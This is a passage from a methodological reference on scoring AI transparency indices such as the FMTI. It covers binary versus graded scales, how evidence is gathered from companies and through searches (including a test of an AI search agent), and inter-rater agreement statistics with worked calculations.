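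A binary score also doesn't show whether the company answered yes or no. In 2025 a company could earn a point either by explaining how outside researchers apply for free credits to use its model or by stating that it offers none. Anyone can download Meta's model weights, so the scorers understood the company to offer no credits and gave it the point. Yet Wan and colleagues list Meta among five companies that disclose providing credits.

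It is less clear how the scorers treated outright refusals. Bommasani and colleagues write that in 2023 they gave points to developers who explicitly said they do not share information about an indicator, though they warn that companies could exploit this. But OpenAI scored zero for the amount of compute, even though it had openly said it was withholding the figure. At least in that case, the scorers did not apply the policy the paper describes.

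It was right not to give points for refusals to disclose. If each refusal by Anthropic, Amazon and Google in 2025 had earned a point, their totals could have risen from 46, 39 and 41 to as much as 73, 72 and 71 (calculated for this reference). At those totals, all three would have overtaken AI21 Labs and come within a point of Writer without disclosing anything more about their models.

A developer that lacks information has a better excuse than one that refuses to disclose it, because it may depend on another company for the facts. Under the 2025 exemption, as Wan and colleagues describe it, a developer earns the point by saying it doesn't have the information and naming that company, so outsiders know whom to ask. But the scoring notes for energy, carbon and water don't require the name. A designer who wants the name should require it in the notes for each indicator.

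This rule can still produce odd results. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in openness about usage because it published findings from a million conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic earned three of the five points for usage data. IBM earned four and Writer earned all five, although both said they lack information about how much their customers use the models and for what. No company published detailed figures for the amount of usage, so Writer must have earned that point without them. It is fair to excuse a company from supplying facts it doesn't have, but giving it the full point scores it the same as a company that discloses them.

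### Graded scales in other indices

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that scores technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression, uses graded scores in its *Corporate Accountability Index* (2020). It divides each indicator into elements and gives each element 100 for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A company's score on an indicator is the average of its element scores, so an indicator with five elements has eleven possible scores.

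Its researchers use one code when a company addresses the subject without giving what the element asks for, and another when they find nothing at all. Both codes score 0, but readers can tell the two cases apart. If an element doesn't apply to a company, the researchers leave it out of the average. This would have addressed the EleutherAI critics' complaint about questions that made no sense for BLOOMZ, but it also gives companies a reason to argue that awkward questions don't apply to them.

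The European Open Source AI Index, created by researchers at Radboud University, rates models as open, partial or closed on fourteen features, including training data, weights, documentation and licence. An earlier version scored these levels as 1, 0.5 and 0. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), by two of the index's creators, argues that openness comes in degrees, and that treating it as yes-or-no lets companies call a model "open source" after releasing little more than its weights. A middle level is valuable here because the index tests companies' claims to be open source, which they make in all-or-nothing terms.

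*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) was written by researchers who also worked on the FMTI. It scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on twelve requirements in the draft law, for a maximum of 48. The five-level scale made sense because the requirements were few and broad. One requirement on compute covered the model's size, the computing power and the training time, which the FMTI later treated as separate questions.

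These examples weaken the claim that binary scoring is simpler. Twelve requirements with four thresholds each need 48 rules, and fourteen features with two thresholds each need 28. Each FMTI decision is easier, but the index needs 100 rules (all totals calculated for this reference).

Raw agreement rates would not show which scale is more reliable, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people choosing scores at random would agree half the time on a two-level scale, a third of the time on three levels and a fifth of the time on five.

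### A real case: Meta's chips

Meta reported 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips for pre-training its two Llama 4 models, but not the number of chips. The year before, it had reported 16,000 A100s for Llama 2.

Chip-hours measure the total work but not the size of the cluster. Meta could have used 10,000 chips for about 31 days or 100,000 chips for about three days, so anyone who wants to know how large a cluster Meta can run also needs the number of chips.

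A three-level rule for this indicator might read:

- **1:** the type and number of chips used for this model, to one significant figure
- **0.5:** only the type or only the number
- **0:** neither, or only the hardware that the company generally uses

Meta scores 0 under the binary rule and 0.5 under the three-level rule. A company that wrote only "we used H100s" would also receive 0.5, so disclosing GPU-hours adds nothing to Meta's score. The three-level rule separates Meta from companies that gave no information, but it still gives unequal disclosures the same score.

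Graded scoring also requires more careful records. The scorers justified the zero by saying that Meta had provided neither the number nor the type, but the passage they were scoring gives the type. Wan and colleagues describe the disclosure correctly. The scorers' mistake does not change the binary score, but on a three-level scale Meta would have lost half a point.

Meta repeated the same figures in its answers to other questions about compute. Under similar three-level rules, drafted for this reference, they could earn partial credit several times:

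| Indicator | What Meta gave | What was missing | Binary score | Three-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | GPU-hours | Total number of operations | 0 | 0.5 |
| Duration | GPU-hours | Calendar time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hardware | Type of chip | Number of chips | 0 | 0.5 |
| Energy | GPU-hours and watts per chip | Total energy | 0 | 0.5 |

Meta earned the point for carbon emissions but not the one for energy use, although its energy use can be calculated from other figures it disclosed. Meta gave a power of 700 watts per chip, and 7.38 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts is about 5,170 megawatt-hours. Dividing Meta's carbon figure of 1,999 tonnes by this total gives 0.387 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The ratio is the same for each of the two models, so Meta almost certainly used this energy total to calculate its emissions.

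Estimating the missing compute figure takes more guesswork. At the rate IBM reported for its own training, Meta's hours would come to about 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ (both estimates are also this report's own calculations). A reader can work out the rough size of the training run but not the exact figure, so half a point seems fair for compute and slightly too low for energy.

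In total, one short table in Meta's documentation would earn two more points under the graded rules. This supports the FMTI's argument about overlap. Strict thresholds stop a company from earning credit repeatedly for the same few numbers. A designer who gives partial credit has to check how many times each fact earns credit.

### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Companies A and B in this example are invented. Each cell gives the binary score and then the three-level score.

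| Indicator | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Type and number: 1 / 1 | Type only: 0 / 0.5 |
| Energy | Total energy used: 1 / 1 | GPU-hours and watts: 0 / 0.5 |
| Duration | Nothing: 0 / 0 | GPU-hours only: 0 / 0.5 |
| Data size | Nothing: 0 / 0 | Total without a breakdown: 0 / 0.5 |
| Compute provider | Nothing: 0 / 0 | Named: 1 / 1 |
| **Total** | **2 / 2** | **1 / 3** |

Suppose Company A fully meets two indicators, while Company B fully meets one and partly meets four. A leads by 2 to 1 on a binary scale that gives no credit for partly met indicators, but B leads by 3 to 2 on a three-level scale that gives each of them half a point. If the binary scale rounded half-points up instead, B would lead by 5 to 2. The rule for half-points can therefore matter as much as the choice of scale.

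Nothing in the documents shows that a partial answer is worth exactly half of a complete one. Let *p* be its value. Company A has 2 points whatever *p* is, and Company B has 1 + 4*p*, so B leads if *p* is greater than 0.25. More generally, when one company has more complete answers and the other has more partial ones, the tie comes at:

p = (difference in complete answers) ÷ (difference in partial answers)

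A designer can calculate the partial-credit value at which any two companies with close totals would tie. If that value is 0.05 or 0.95, most people would agree on the order. If it is near 0.5, the order depends on a partial-credit value that the designer chose largely for convenience.

### Choosing a scale

Binary scores work best in an index with many narrow questions, each about a single fact, such as who supplied the computers. They also suit questions where a partial answer is no use. For example, an outsider cannot build a network from half a description of it.

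The two scales also give companies different incentives. Meta could gain a full point on a binary scale by adding the number of chips, but only half a point on a three-level scale. If Meta is determined to keep the number secret, however, the binary scale gives it no reason to publish the chip type.

Graded scores are better for a short index with broad items, or where most companies give partial answers and binary scoring would put nearly all of them at zero. They can also track gradual change. Meta and AI21 both disclosed less about their hardware than before, but on the binary scale Meta's score fell from one to zero and AI21's didn't change. A three-level scale would record Meta's change more accurately, but would capture AI21's only if the top level required a separate number for each type of chip.

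For an index like the FMTI, it may be best to keep the binary total and also publish a yes or no for each part of an answer. Meta's entry for hardware would then read "type: yes; number: no", and readers could calculate their own strict, lenient or graded totals. This would give scorers more work, so the team could limit it to the indicators where partial answers are common. The same record could distinguish between "does not do this", "does not know" and "refuses to disclose".

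## Gathering the evidence that will be scored

Scorers can only judge the documents in front of them. If nobody finds the page where a company gives its energy use, the company scores zero, however well the team worded the indicator. The FMTI team has gathered its evidence differently in each edition:

| Edition | Who gathered the evidence | What counted | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The team, through a fixed search | What developers had published by September 15, 2023 | Pages outside the search, and facts a company would have given if asked |
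| 2024 | The companies, in written reports | Anything a company was willing to make public, old or new | Companies that declined, and published facts that a company overlooked |
| 2025 | Seven companies, and the team for six others | Both of the above | Unpublished facts about the six companies that wrote no report |

### Searching up to a cut-off date

In 2023 the team chose keywords for each indicator and listed core documents for each developer, such as the model's technical paper and terms of use. Researchers searched those documents for the keywords. They also used Google to search the developer's website for each keyword together with the model's name, and read the first ten results. For GPT-4's energy use, they searched openai.com for "gpt-4 energy" and "gpt-4 efficien", presumably to catch both "efficient" and "efficiency". They used private browser windows so that their search histories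 would not affect the results, and they saved an archived copy of each page they relied on.

Anyone can repeat a search like this, and the archived copies settle arguments about what a page contained at the time. But the resulting scores are more likely to be too low than too high. A researcher could stop after finding one piece of evidence that fully justified a point, while a zero usually meant that every search had failed, so a company lost the point if the searches missed the relevant page.

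The choice of websites to search also affects which evidence is found. For Google, the team's keyword searches covered only ai.google, although several of the core documents were on other Google sites. Stability AI kept the main page for its model on Hugging Face, outside the website that the team searched. The list of core documents made up for such gaps, so a designer who leaves one important document off the list can lower a company's score by several points.

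Bommasani and colleagues described the weaknesses of this method when they replaced it in 2024. Researchers can miss information, and public documents often address an indicator only indirectly, so scorers have to rely more on their own judgement. Companies have no opportunity to disclose more, and the search takes a lot of work. Missing information may have been a small problem in 2023, since the eight companies that contested their draft scores gained only 1.25 points on average.

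In a footnote, they also ask whether information is public if a systematic, high-effort search cannot find it. A customer is unlikely to find a page that trained researchers missed. The designer should decide in advance whether the index measures what a company has published or what a determined reader can find, because a missed page is an error only under the first definition.

### Asking the companies

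For the 2024 edition, the team asked 19 developers to write a report addressing all 100 indicators, and 14 did. Newly disclosed information raised the average score by 14.2 points. Companies had to state even obvious facts to get credit for them. For example, a company that trained its model on its own computers earned the point for hardware ownership only if it said so.

This method leaves out companies that decline to take part. Cohere and Inflection, which the team had scored in 2023, declined and dropped out of the index. The method can also miss published information, because the team scored a blank answer as zero, assuming that companies knew their own documents best. Yet in 2023 the team had several times found information in a company's documents that the company did not think was enough to earn the point.

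Bommasani and colleagues also warn that a developer choosing its own flagship model could pick the one it documents best. They say they knew too little about the companies' operations to check whether that model was the most important one.

Another risk of relying on answers written for an index is that the scorers may be the only people who read them closely, whereas many people read a technical paper and may notice a mistake in it. For example, the scorers did not comment on the mismatch between IBM's processor count and its GPU-hours.

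### Combining the two methods

The seven companies that wrote reports for 2025 had all done so the year before. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to collect information from different departments and get approval to release it. Wan and colleagues describe some of the reasons other companies gave for declining. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell to businesses.

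Wan and colleagues compiled reports for six companies that did not write their own, using the companies' websites, GitHub pages, papers and filings with regulators. A Chinese speaker did an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that searching Google in English may have made some information harder to find.

Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes all thirteen reports together, but a zero means something slightly different depending on who prepared the report. In a report the company wrote, a zero means that the company saw the question and did not give a sufficient answer, while in one the team prepared, it may only mean that the team found nothing. The six companies with team-prepared reports could correct the drafts, but Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as having engaged at that stage.

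### Why company-prepared reports score higher

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25 (calculated for this reference from the published totals). The gap differs by domain:

| Domain | Points available | Mean, company-prepared | Mean, team-prepared | Indicators where only company-prepared reports earned a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 14.1 | 3.5 | 59% |
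| Model | 30 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 17% |
| Downstream | 36 | 23.0 | 11.7 | 22% |

The means in the table are estimates made for this reference, because the published description of the gap appears to contain an error. Wan and colleagues write that companies without their own reports scored on 25 percent of the upstream indicators, 57 percent of the model indicators and 51 percent of the downstream ones. Those scores would give an average total of about 44, but the actual average is 25. The numbers fit if they are ratios, meaning that team-prepared reports earned 25 percent as many upstream points as company-prepared ones, and so on, so the table treats them as ratios.

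Measured as a ratio, the gap is by far the widest upstream. In points, it is slightly larger downstream.

Because IBM earned every upstream point, the 59 percent (20 of the 34 upstream indicators) is just the share of indicators on which all six team-prepared reports scored zero. It would have been the same if the other six companies that wrote reports had disclosed nothing upstream.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall gap. The main one is that a company can disclose facts in its report, such as its organization chart, that the team could not have found or would have struggled to find. The other is self-selection, meaning that companies willing to write a report may be more open in general.

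To look for self-selection, they compared scores on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public:

- the training code
- the model's weights
- a change log
- terms of use
- documentation for responsible use
- intermediate tokens, which are the working that a model produces before its final answer

Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. If new information explained the whole gap, the two groups should have scored about the same on these points, so self-selection probably explains part of it.

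The share of the gap that self-selection explains depends on the calculation. Company-prepared reports scored 1.1 points higher on the six indicators, or 18 percent of the available points, compared with a gap of 29 percent on the whole index. By this measure, self-selection would explain about 60 percent of the gap. Comparing ratios gives a lower estimate. On these indicators, team-prepared reports earned 76 percent as many points as company-prepared ones. If the same ratio held for all 100, the team-prepared average would be about 41, and self-selection would explain 13 of the 29 points, or a little under half. Both estimates were calculated for this reference.

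Neither estimate is strong, because both treat the six indicators as typical of the whole index. Every company earned the points for a change log and terms of use, so those two indicators cannot separate the groups. Only IBM earned the point for code. Five companies released their weights, and three of them had written their own reports. On the remaining two indicators, intermediate tokens and responsible-use documentation, the seven companies with their own reports earned all 14 points and the other six earned 7 of 12 (calculated for this reference by subtracting the other points from the group totals). Most of the evidence for self-selection therefore comes from the five points those six companies missed.

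Some of those five may not be due to secrecy. Wan and colleagues reason that the team could have found anything public, but it may still have missed some. A company's report points scorers to the right page. The company also writes its answers with the scoring notes at hand, so it can add the one detail a rule requires, which whoever wrote a model card months earlier could not do. This advantage is separate from new information and self-selection, and it could affect every domain.

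Two companies, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the index team in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, to 46, and Mistral's fell by 37. These drops don't show how much the change in method mattered, because the indicators had also changed and Mistral had replaced an open-weight flagship with a closed-weight one. Anthropic still scored higher than four companies that wrote their own reports.

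A better test would be to compile both kinds of report for the same company. The team could search for public information about all thirteen companies before reading any submissions. For each company that wrote a report, the difference between its search-only score and its final score would show how much the report added. Comparing the search-only scores of companies that wrote reports with those of companies that didn't would show how much the two groups already differed in openness. Publishing these scores would also let readers compare all the companies on the same kind of evidence. This approach would take more work, though automated searching might reduce it.

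### The 2025 test of a search agent

The team built an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its own next steps, and tested it on the six companies that had not written reports. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, it received the question, the scoring notes and an example answer. It could make up to ten searches of the company's own pages, including those on GitHub and Hugging Face, and read PDF files. It then returned a score, a confidence level, the evidence with links, a list of what was missing, and its reasons.

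Team members searched the same kinds of sources separately. Annotators from the team then compared the results for each indicator and marked whether the agent had found more, less, or similar information.

| Domain | Indicators per company where the agent missed information | Indicators per company where the agent found additional information |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
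| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All | 8 | 13 |

The agent did better than the team for five companies and tied with it for Alibaba, where each found more than the other on 16 indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that the agent was weak on upstream indicators because the relevant facts tend to be in a few long documents that require careful reading. Downstream information is often scattered over many pages, and the agent was good at finding it. If people can search for only some of the indicators, the designer should therefore assign them the ones on data and compute.

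The agent also returned false positives, meaning passages that looked relevant but did not bear on the indicator. The human searchers' mistakes were mostly omissions. The agent wrote much longer answers than the team, and checking them sometimes required deep knowledge of the field. The team's search had taken weeks of work, but Wan and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate or the time spent checking, so it is hard to know how much labour an agent would save.

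No published score came from the agent, but the team added its relevant findings to the reports, and those findings could have changed a human scorer's decision. This would have helped the six companies without their own reports and narrowed their gap with the other seven.

The results describe the information found rather than the points earned. An additional page may only add detail about something that had already earned the point, or may still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic was one of the six companies, so its own model was searching for evidence about it. The agent missed information on 9 of Anthropic's indicators and found more on 13, which is close to the average and gives no sign of special treatment. Claude 4 dates from the spring of 2025 and is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so anyone planning to use an agent should repeat the test with a current model.

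Comparing two searches does not directly show what both of them missed, but their overlap allows an estimate. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose the team finds 40 relevant facts and the agent finds 44, with 32 in common:

estimated total = (40 × 44) ÷ 32 = 55

Together the two searches found 52 different facts, so about three are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If both miss the same obscure pages, which is likely when they cover the same websites, the true number will be higher.

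### Using language models to score documents

Later work has tested language models on judging documents, a separate task from finding them. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how developers of code-writing models disclose their models' ethical sourcing, used a language model to score documentation for 26 models on a scale from 0 to 5. Two people independently scored 80 of the items. They gave exactly the same score 79 percent of the time, while the language model matched a human score 69 percent of the time.

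The study also reports weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.87 between the two people and 0.80 between the language model and the people. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 80 items, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.19 below the human pair's kappa to 0.02 above it. The model may therefore be about as reliable as a second person, or noticeably less reliable.

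*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested how well ten language models could judge whether technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act. The models received the same documents as human experts and nearly the same instructions. OpenAI's o3 mini agreed least with the experts, though its kappa of 0.624 is still fairly good. It scored 54.2 percent of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7 percent lower, even though the prompts were designed to discourage flattery and easy agreement.

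A bias like this is worse for an index than random mistakes, which partly cancel out over 100 indicators. If a model scores every company too high by the same amount, the totals rise but the ranking may not change. But a model that scores long, confident answers too high will favour companies that write their own reports. Designers should check whether a model's errors tend to raise or lower scores, as well as its agreement rate, separately for company-prepared and team-prepared reports.

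Using several models can reduce random mistakes. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system that searches for documentation automatically, has three language models label it "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and uses the majority label. On a yes-or-no question, if three scorers each make independent mistakes 10 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 3 percent of the time (calculated for this reference). But language models can share the same bias, and if most of them give labels that are too generous, the majority label will be too generous as well. With three labels, all three models can also disagree, so the designer needs a rule for that case.

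None of these systems can give credit for a document its search did not find. A fully automated index would need a search test like the FMTI's as well as a scoring test.

### Example answers in the report template

Along with the example answers, the team asked companies in 2025 to put the facts in the report itself, whereas earlier answers had often just pointed to a technical paper or policy. IBM's answer on risk testing, for instance, lists seven results, from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, on a test where higher is better, so a scorer can see whether the required results are there. Wan and colleagues found that the longer answers of 2025 more often addressed the specific elements needed for a point, which reduces the guesswork that had been a problem in 2023.

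Imitating the examples, as IBM did, does little harm when an indicator requires a number, because a company that copies the layout of an example about energy use still has to supply its own figure. But when an indicator requires a description, a company can rearrange the example's wording and disclose very little. The examples may also widen the gap between company-written and team-prepared reports, since they help only companies that write their own.

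Before sending out the template, a designer can test for the problem by changing the company name in an example answer and mixing that answer in with real ones. If scorers award the point without noticing that the answer contains nothing specific to the company, the notes should require a checkable detail. Printing a failing answer beside the passing one would also help companies see where the threshold lies. Language models used as scorers need the same test, since a model with the example in its prompt may give the point to answers just because they resemble it.

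## Scoring twice and measuring agreement

Once the evidence is collected, the FMTI team has two researchers score every indicator for every company. Each reads the evidence against the scoring notes and enters a 0 or a 1. The team uses two scorers because with only one, an obvious disclosure and a close call would look identical in the results.

Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2023 the two scorers worked independently. Each recorded a score, the pages it rested on, and a written justification that compared the evidence with the scoring rule. The researchers then checked these first scores for errors. Where two scores differed, the pair discussed the case and agreed on one, and they merged their sources and reasons into a single record for the company to see. Anyone who copies this procedure should count the disagreements before the error check, because a later count will overstate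 how well the scorers agreed.

The team scored in much the same way in the next two editions:

| Edition | Pairs scored | Disagreements | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimate) |

The estimates in the last column, and all other calculations in this section without a named source, are original to this report.

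### Cohen's kappa

If most companies score 0 on most indicators, two scorers who write down 0 every time will agree almost perfectly without reading a single document. Cohen's kappa subtracts this kind of chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

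To work it out for 2023, start from the mean final score of 37 and assume that each scorer awarded a point in 37 percent of cases. Two people handing out points at random at that rate would both award one 13.7 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37) and both withhold it 39.7 percent of the time (0.63 × 0.63). Chance agreement is therefore 53.4 percent, which gives:

κ = (0.852 − 0.534) ÷ (1 − 0.534) = 0.318 ÷ 0.466 ≈ 0.68

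Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67. The small difference probably arises because 37 percent is the final award rate, while kappa depends on the two researchers' initial scores. An initial rate of about 34 or 35 percent would produce 0.67.

Wan and colleagues report the raw agreement rate for 2025 but not kappa, so readers have to estimate kappa themselves. Using the final mean score of 40.69 as the percentage of points awarded gives 0.78. But scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies saw their draft scores, so the scorers' own award rate was probably closer to 31 percent, which gives 0.75.

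Whether 0.75 is good depends on the scale used. Bommasani and colleagues call their 0.67 "substantial", the term that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch gave to values from 0.61 to 0.80 in a scale they published in 1977. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised another measure of agreement, recommended drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Both scales are conventions, and neither was designed for ranking companies.

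The estimates for 2025 are also somewhat generous because they assume that a guesser would treat all companies alike. Someone who knew only that IBM discloses a lot and xAI very little could guess much better. If we calculate chance agreement for each company from its own final total and then average the results, chance agreement rises from 52 to 62 percent and kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.72.

### When kappa misleads

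When almost all the scores are the same, two people will often agree by chance, so kappa can be low even if they agree on nearly everything. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 recorded runs of AI agents. On one question they agreed 74.2 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.306 because each had answered "yes" at least 69 percent of the time.

The same study also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, which was 0.595 on that question. AC1 has the same form as kappa but defines chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. As the answers become more one-sided, chance agreement shrinks under this definition but grows under kappa's.

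The difference matters for companies at the ends of a transparency ranking. Suppose that the 2025 scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of indicators for both Google and xAI, and that their award rates matched the final scores:

| Company | Award rate | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 41% | 89.4% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| xAI | 14% | 89.4% | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Although the scorers disagreed equally often, their agreement on xAI was worse by kappa and better by AC1. A designer who compares companies or subjects by kappa alone may therefore rewrite questions that caused no unusual disagreement. Reports should always give the raw agreement rate alongside kappa.

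Kappa also depends on the number of possible answers. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up information in documents, annotators agreed on the main classification 89.83 percent of the time, almost the same as the FMTI's rate for 2025. But their kappa was 0.87, because choosing among more categories lowered chance agreement to about 23 percent. It is therefore hard to compare kappas from a two-level index and a study with many categories.

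### Graded scores and more than two scorers

On a graded scale, plain kappa counts a disagreement between "none" and "partial" the same as one between "none" and "full". Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily, but the designer has to choose how much more, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven methods of governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weighting, 0.63 when the penalty grew in proportion to the difference, and 0.74 when it grew with the square of the difference. The study rightly committed to the squared penalty before anyone compared the ratings. It warns that changing one rating would move the result by about 0.13, and it gives the raw counts as the clearer summary for such a small sample.

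Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of scorers, with scores missing, and with different people scoring different items. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The designer chooses how much each disagreement counts. Suppose two people score 100 disclosures as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the designer squares the difference between their scores. A difference of 0.5 then counts as 0.25, and a difference of 1 counts as 1. If the two people differ by 0.5 on twelve disclosures and by 1 on two, the observed disagreement is (12 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.05.

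If half their scores are 0, 30 percent are 0.5 and 20 percent are 1, two scores drawn at random would differ by an average of 0.305 on the same measure. Ignoring a small correction for sample size, alpha is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.305, or about 0.84. If all fourteen disagreements had been two steps wide, alpha would have been 0.54, with the agreement rate still at 86 percent.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used alpha for a task similar to scoring a transparency index. They graded, from 0 to 3, how fully developers and outside researchers report evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Sixteen volunteers scored the reports in changing pairs, which ordinary kappa is not designed for. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published with a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. The two scores matched exactly on 85.4 percent of the double-scored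 items and were within one point of each other on 96.2 percent.

They scored only a sample of 390 items twice. That is enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and it saves a lot of work. But the second scorer can't catch mistakes in items that only one person scored. Scoring everything twice, as the FMTI does, makes sense for an index that publishes a rank for each of thirteen companies.

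### From disagreements to error in a total

Kappa does not tell a reader whether a lead of two points means anything. For that, the disagreements have to be turned into points.

In 2025 the scorers disagreed on 138 pairs across thirteen companies, or about 10.6 indicators per company. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of scoring scales, that a coin toss settled each of these. Each dispute then adds a typical error of half a point, and independent errors combine by their squares:

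- Typical error of one total: 0.5 × √10.6 ≈ 1.6 points
- Typical error of the gap between two totals: 1.6 × √2 ≈ 2.3 points
- Gap that coin tosses alone would exceed only 5 percent of the time: 1.96 × 2.3 ≈ 4.5 points

On these assumptions, a gap of less than about 4.5 points is weak evidence that one company disclosed more than the other. Six of the twelve gaps between neighbours in the 2025 ranking are smaller than that, including Google's two-point lead over Amazon. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, at 35, 32 and 31, are too close to rank. Anthropic's five-point lead over Google is just above the threshold, while AI21 Labs' 20-point lead over Anthropic is well above it. In 2023 and 2024, with nearly 15 disputed indicators per company, the threshold was about 5.3 points.

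The coin-toss assumption is pessimistic in one respect. The researchers discussed each case with the documents in front of them, which would usually have corrected a mistake such as a missed page. If repeating the discussion would produce the same answer four times out of five, the typical error of a total falls to 1.3 points and the threshold for a gap between two totals falls to about 3.6.

It is too optimistic in another respect, because it treats the disputes as unrelated, when a strict scorer tends to be strict on many indicators at once. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts who rated AI responses on mental health disagreed systematically. When one gave high scores, the others tended to give low ones, because they held different views of what an AI system should do. On one factor, covering boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.203,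 worse than chance. Deciding whether a company has stated its energy use is much easier than judging advice to someone in distress, but a milder version of the same problem could affect questions such as whether a description is "clear".

If the disputes within a company are correlated, the error grows:

typical error = 0.5 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of disputes and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10.6 disputes and a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of a total is 2.8 points, and a gap between two totals would need to be nearly 8 points to count as good evidence of a difference. If the same two people scored one indicator for all companies, rather than all indicators for one company, a scorer's strictness would affect the companies more evenly.

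The figure of 10.6 disputes per company is an average. A company that answers everything either fully or not at all may cause three disputes, while one that gives many partial answers may cause twenty. The typical errors in their scores would then be 0.9 and 2.2 points, so a single margin for the whole ranking would be too wide for some companies and too narrow for others.

### Why scorers disagree

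Bommasani and colleagues report that the two researchers disagreed in 2023 mainly because one had overlooked something relevant or because they had read the fine detail of a rule differently. Better searching and clearer answers help reduce oversights, but only better wording of the rules helps reduce differences in interpretation.

Comparing the three editions gives a rough idea of which cause mattered more. In 2024 the rules stayed the same but companies wrote their own reports. Bommasani and colleagues expected this to make scoring less subjective, but the agreement rate barely changed, from 85.2 to 85.3 percent. In 2025, after the team had rewritten most of the rules, the rate rose to 89.4 percent. If the pairs were independent, a rise that large would happen by chance less than once in 500 tries.

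This suggests that vague rules caused more of the disagreement than scattered evidence did, but the comparison is heavily confounded. More companies in 2024 disclosed enough information for their scores to be open to dispute, so the new reports may have removed some disputes while creating others. The 2025 companies also had example answers to follow and put the facts in the reports themselves.

Blank answers may also have raised the agreement rate, because two scorers will nearly always give a blank answer a zero. If, say, 500 of the 1,300 answers had been blank and the scorers had agreed on all of them, they would have disagreed on 17 percent of the rest. An index can therefore appear to become more reliable when companies disclose less. Reporting the agreement rate separately for answers that contain some relevant information would show whether this has happened.

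People are also inconsistent with themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested this by giving annotators some questions twice. On average, they gave the same score 82 percent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The study repeated only five questions and used a scale with a middle level, so these figures don't indicate how consistent scorers would be on a binary index. But the test takes little effort to run. If a scorer scores the same disclosure differently a month later, a clearer rule would help the two scorers more than a longer discussion.

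### What agreement cannot show

Two scorers can agree on a score and both be wrong. If their mistakes were independent, this would rarely happen. An agreement rate of 89.4 percent would mean that each scorer was wrong about 5.6 percent of the time, and that both were wrong on only about 4 of the 1,300 pairs.

The two scorers are unlikely to be independent, because they belong to the team that wrote the rules, read the same evidence, and have talked about the indicators for months. Meta earned the point for data size without giving the breakdown that the notes require. Both scorers may have overlooked that requirement, or one may have noticed it and then yielded in the discussion. Only their scores from before the discussion could show which happened.

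The agreement rate does not measure whether scorers treat companies consistently. Two scorers could both accept a loose description from one company and, a week later, both reject a similar one from another. In 2024 the team reviewed the reports, aiming to hold all developers to one standard on each indicator. Wan and colleagues nevertheless report that a few scores changed late in the 2025 process because the team had to make its criteria consistent across companies.

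An average over 100 indicators can hide a few on which scorers often disagree. The 138 disputes in 2025 might have been spread evenly, at one or two per indicator. Or 20 indicators might have had six disputes each, with 18 disputes among the other 80. The overall agreement rate would be 89.4 percent in both cases, but in the second the scorers would have agreed on only 54 percent of the scores for those 20 indicators, slightly more than if they had scored by tossing coins.

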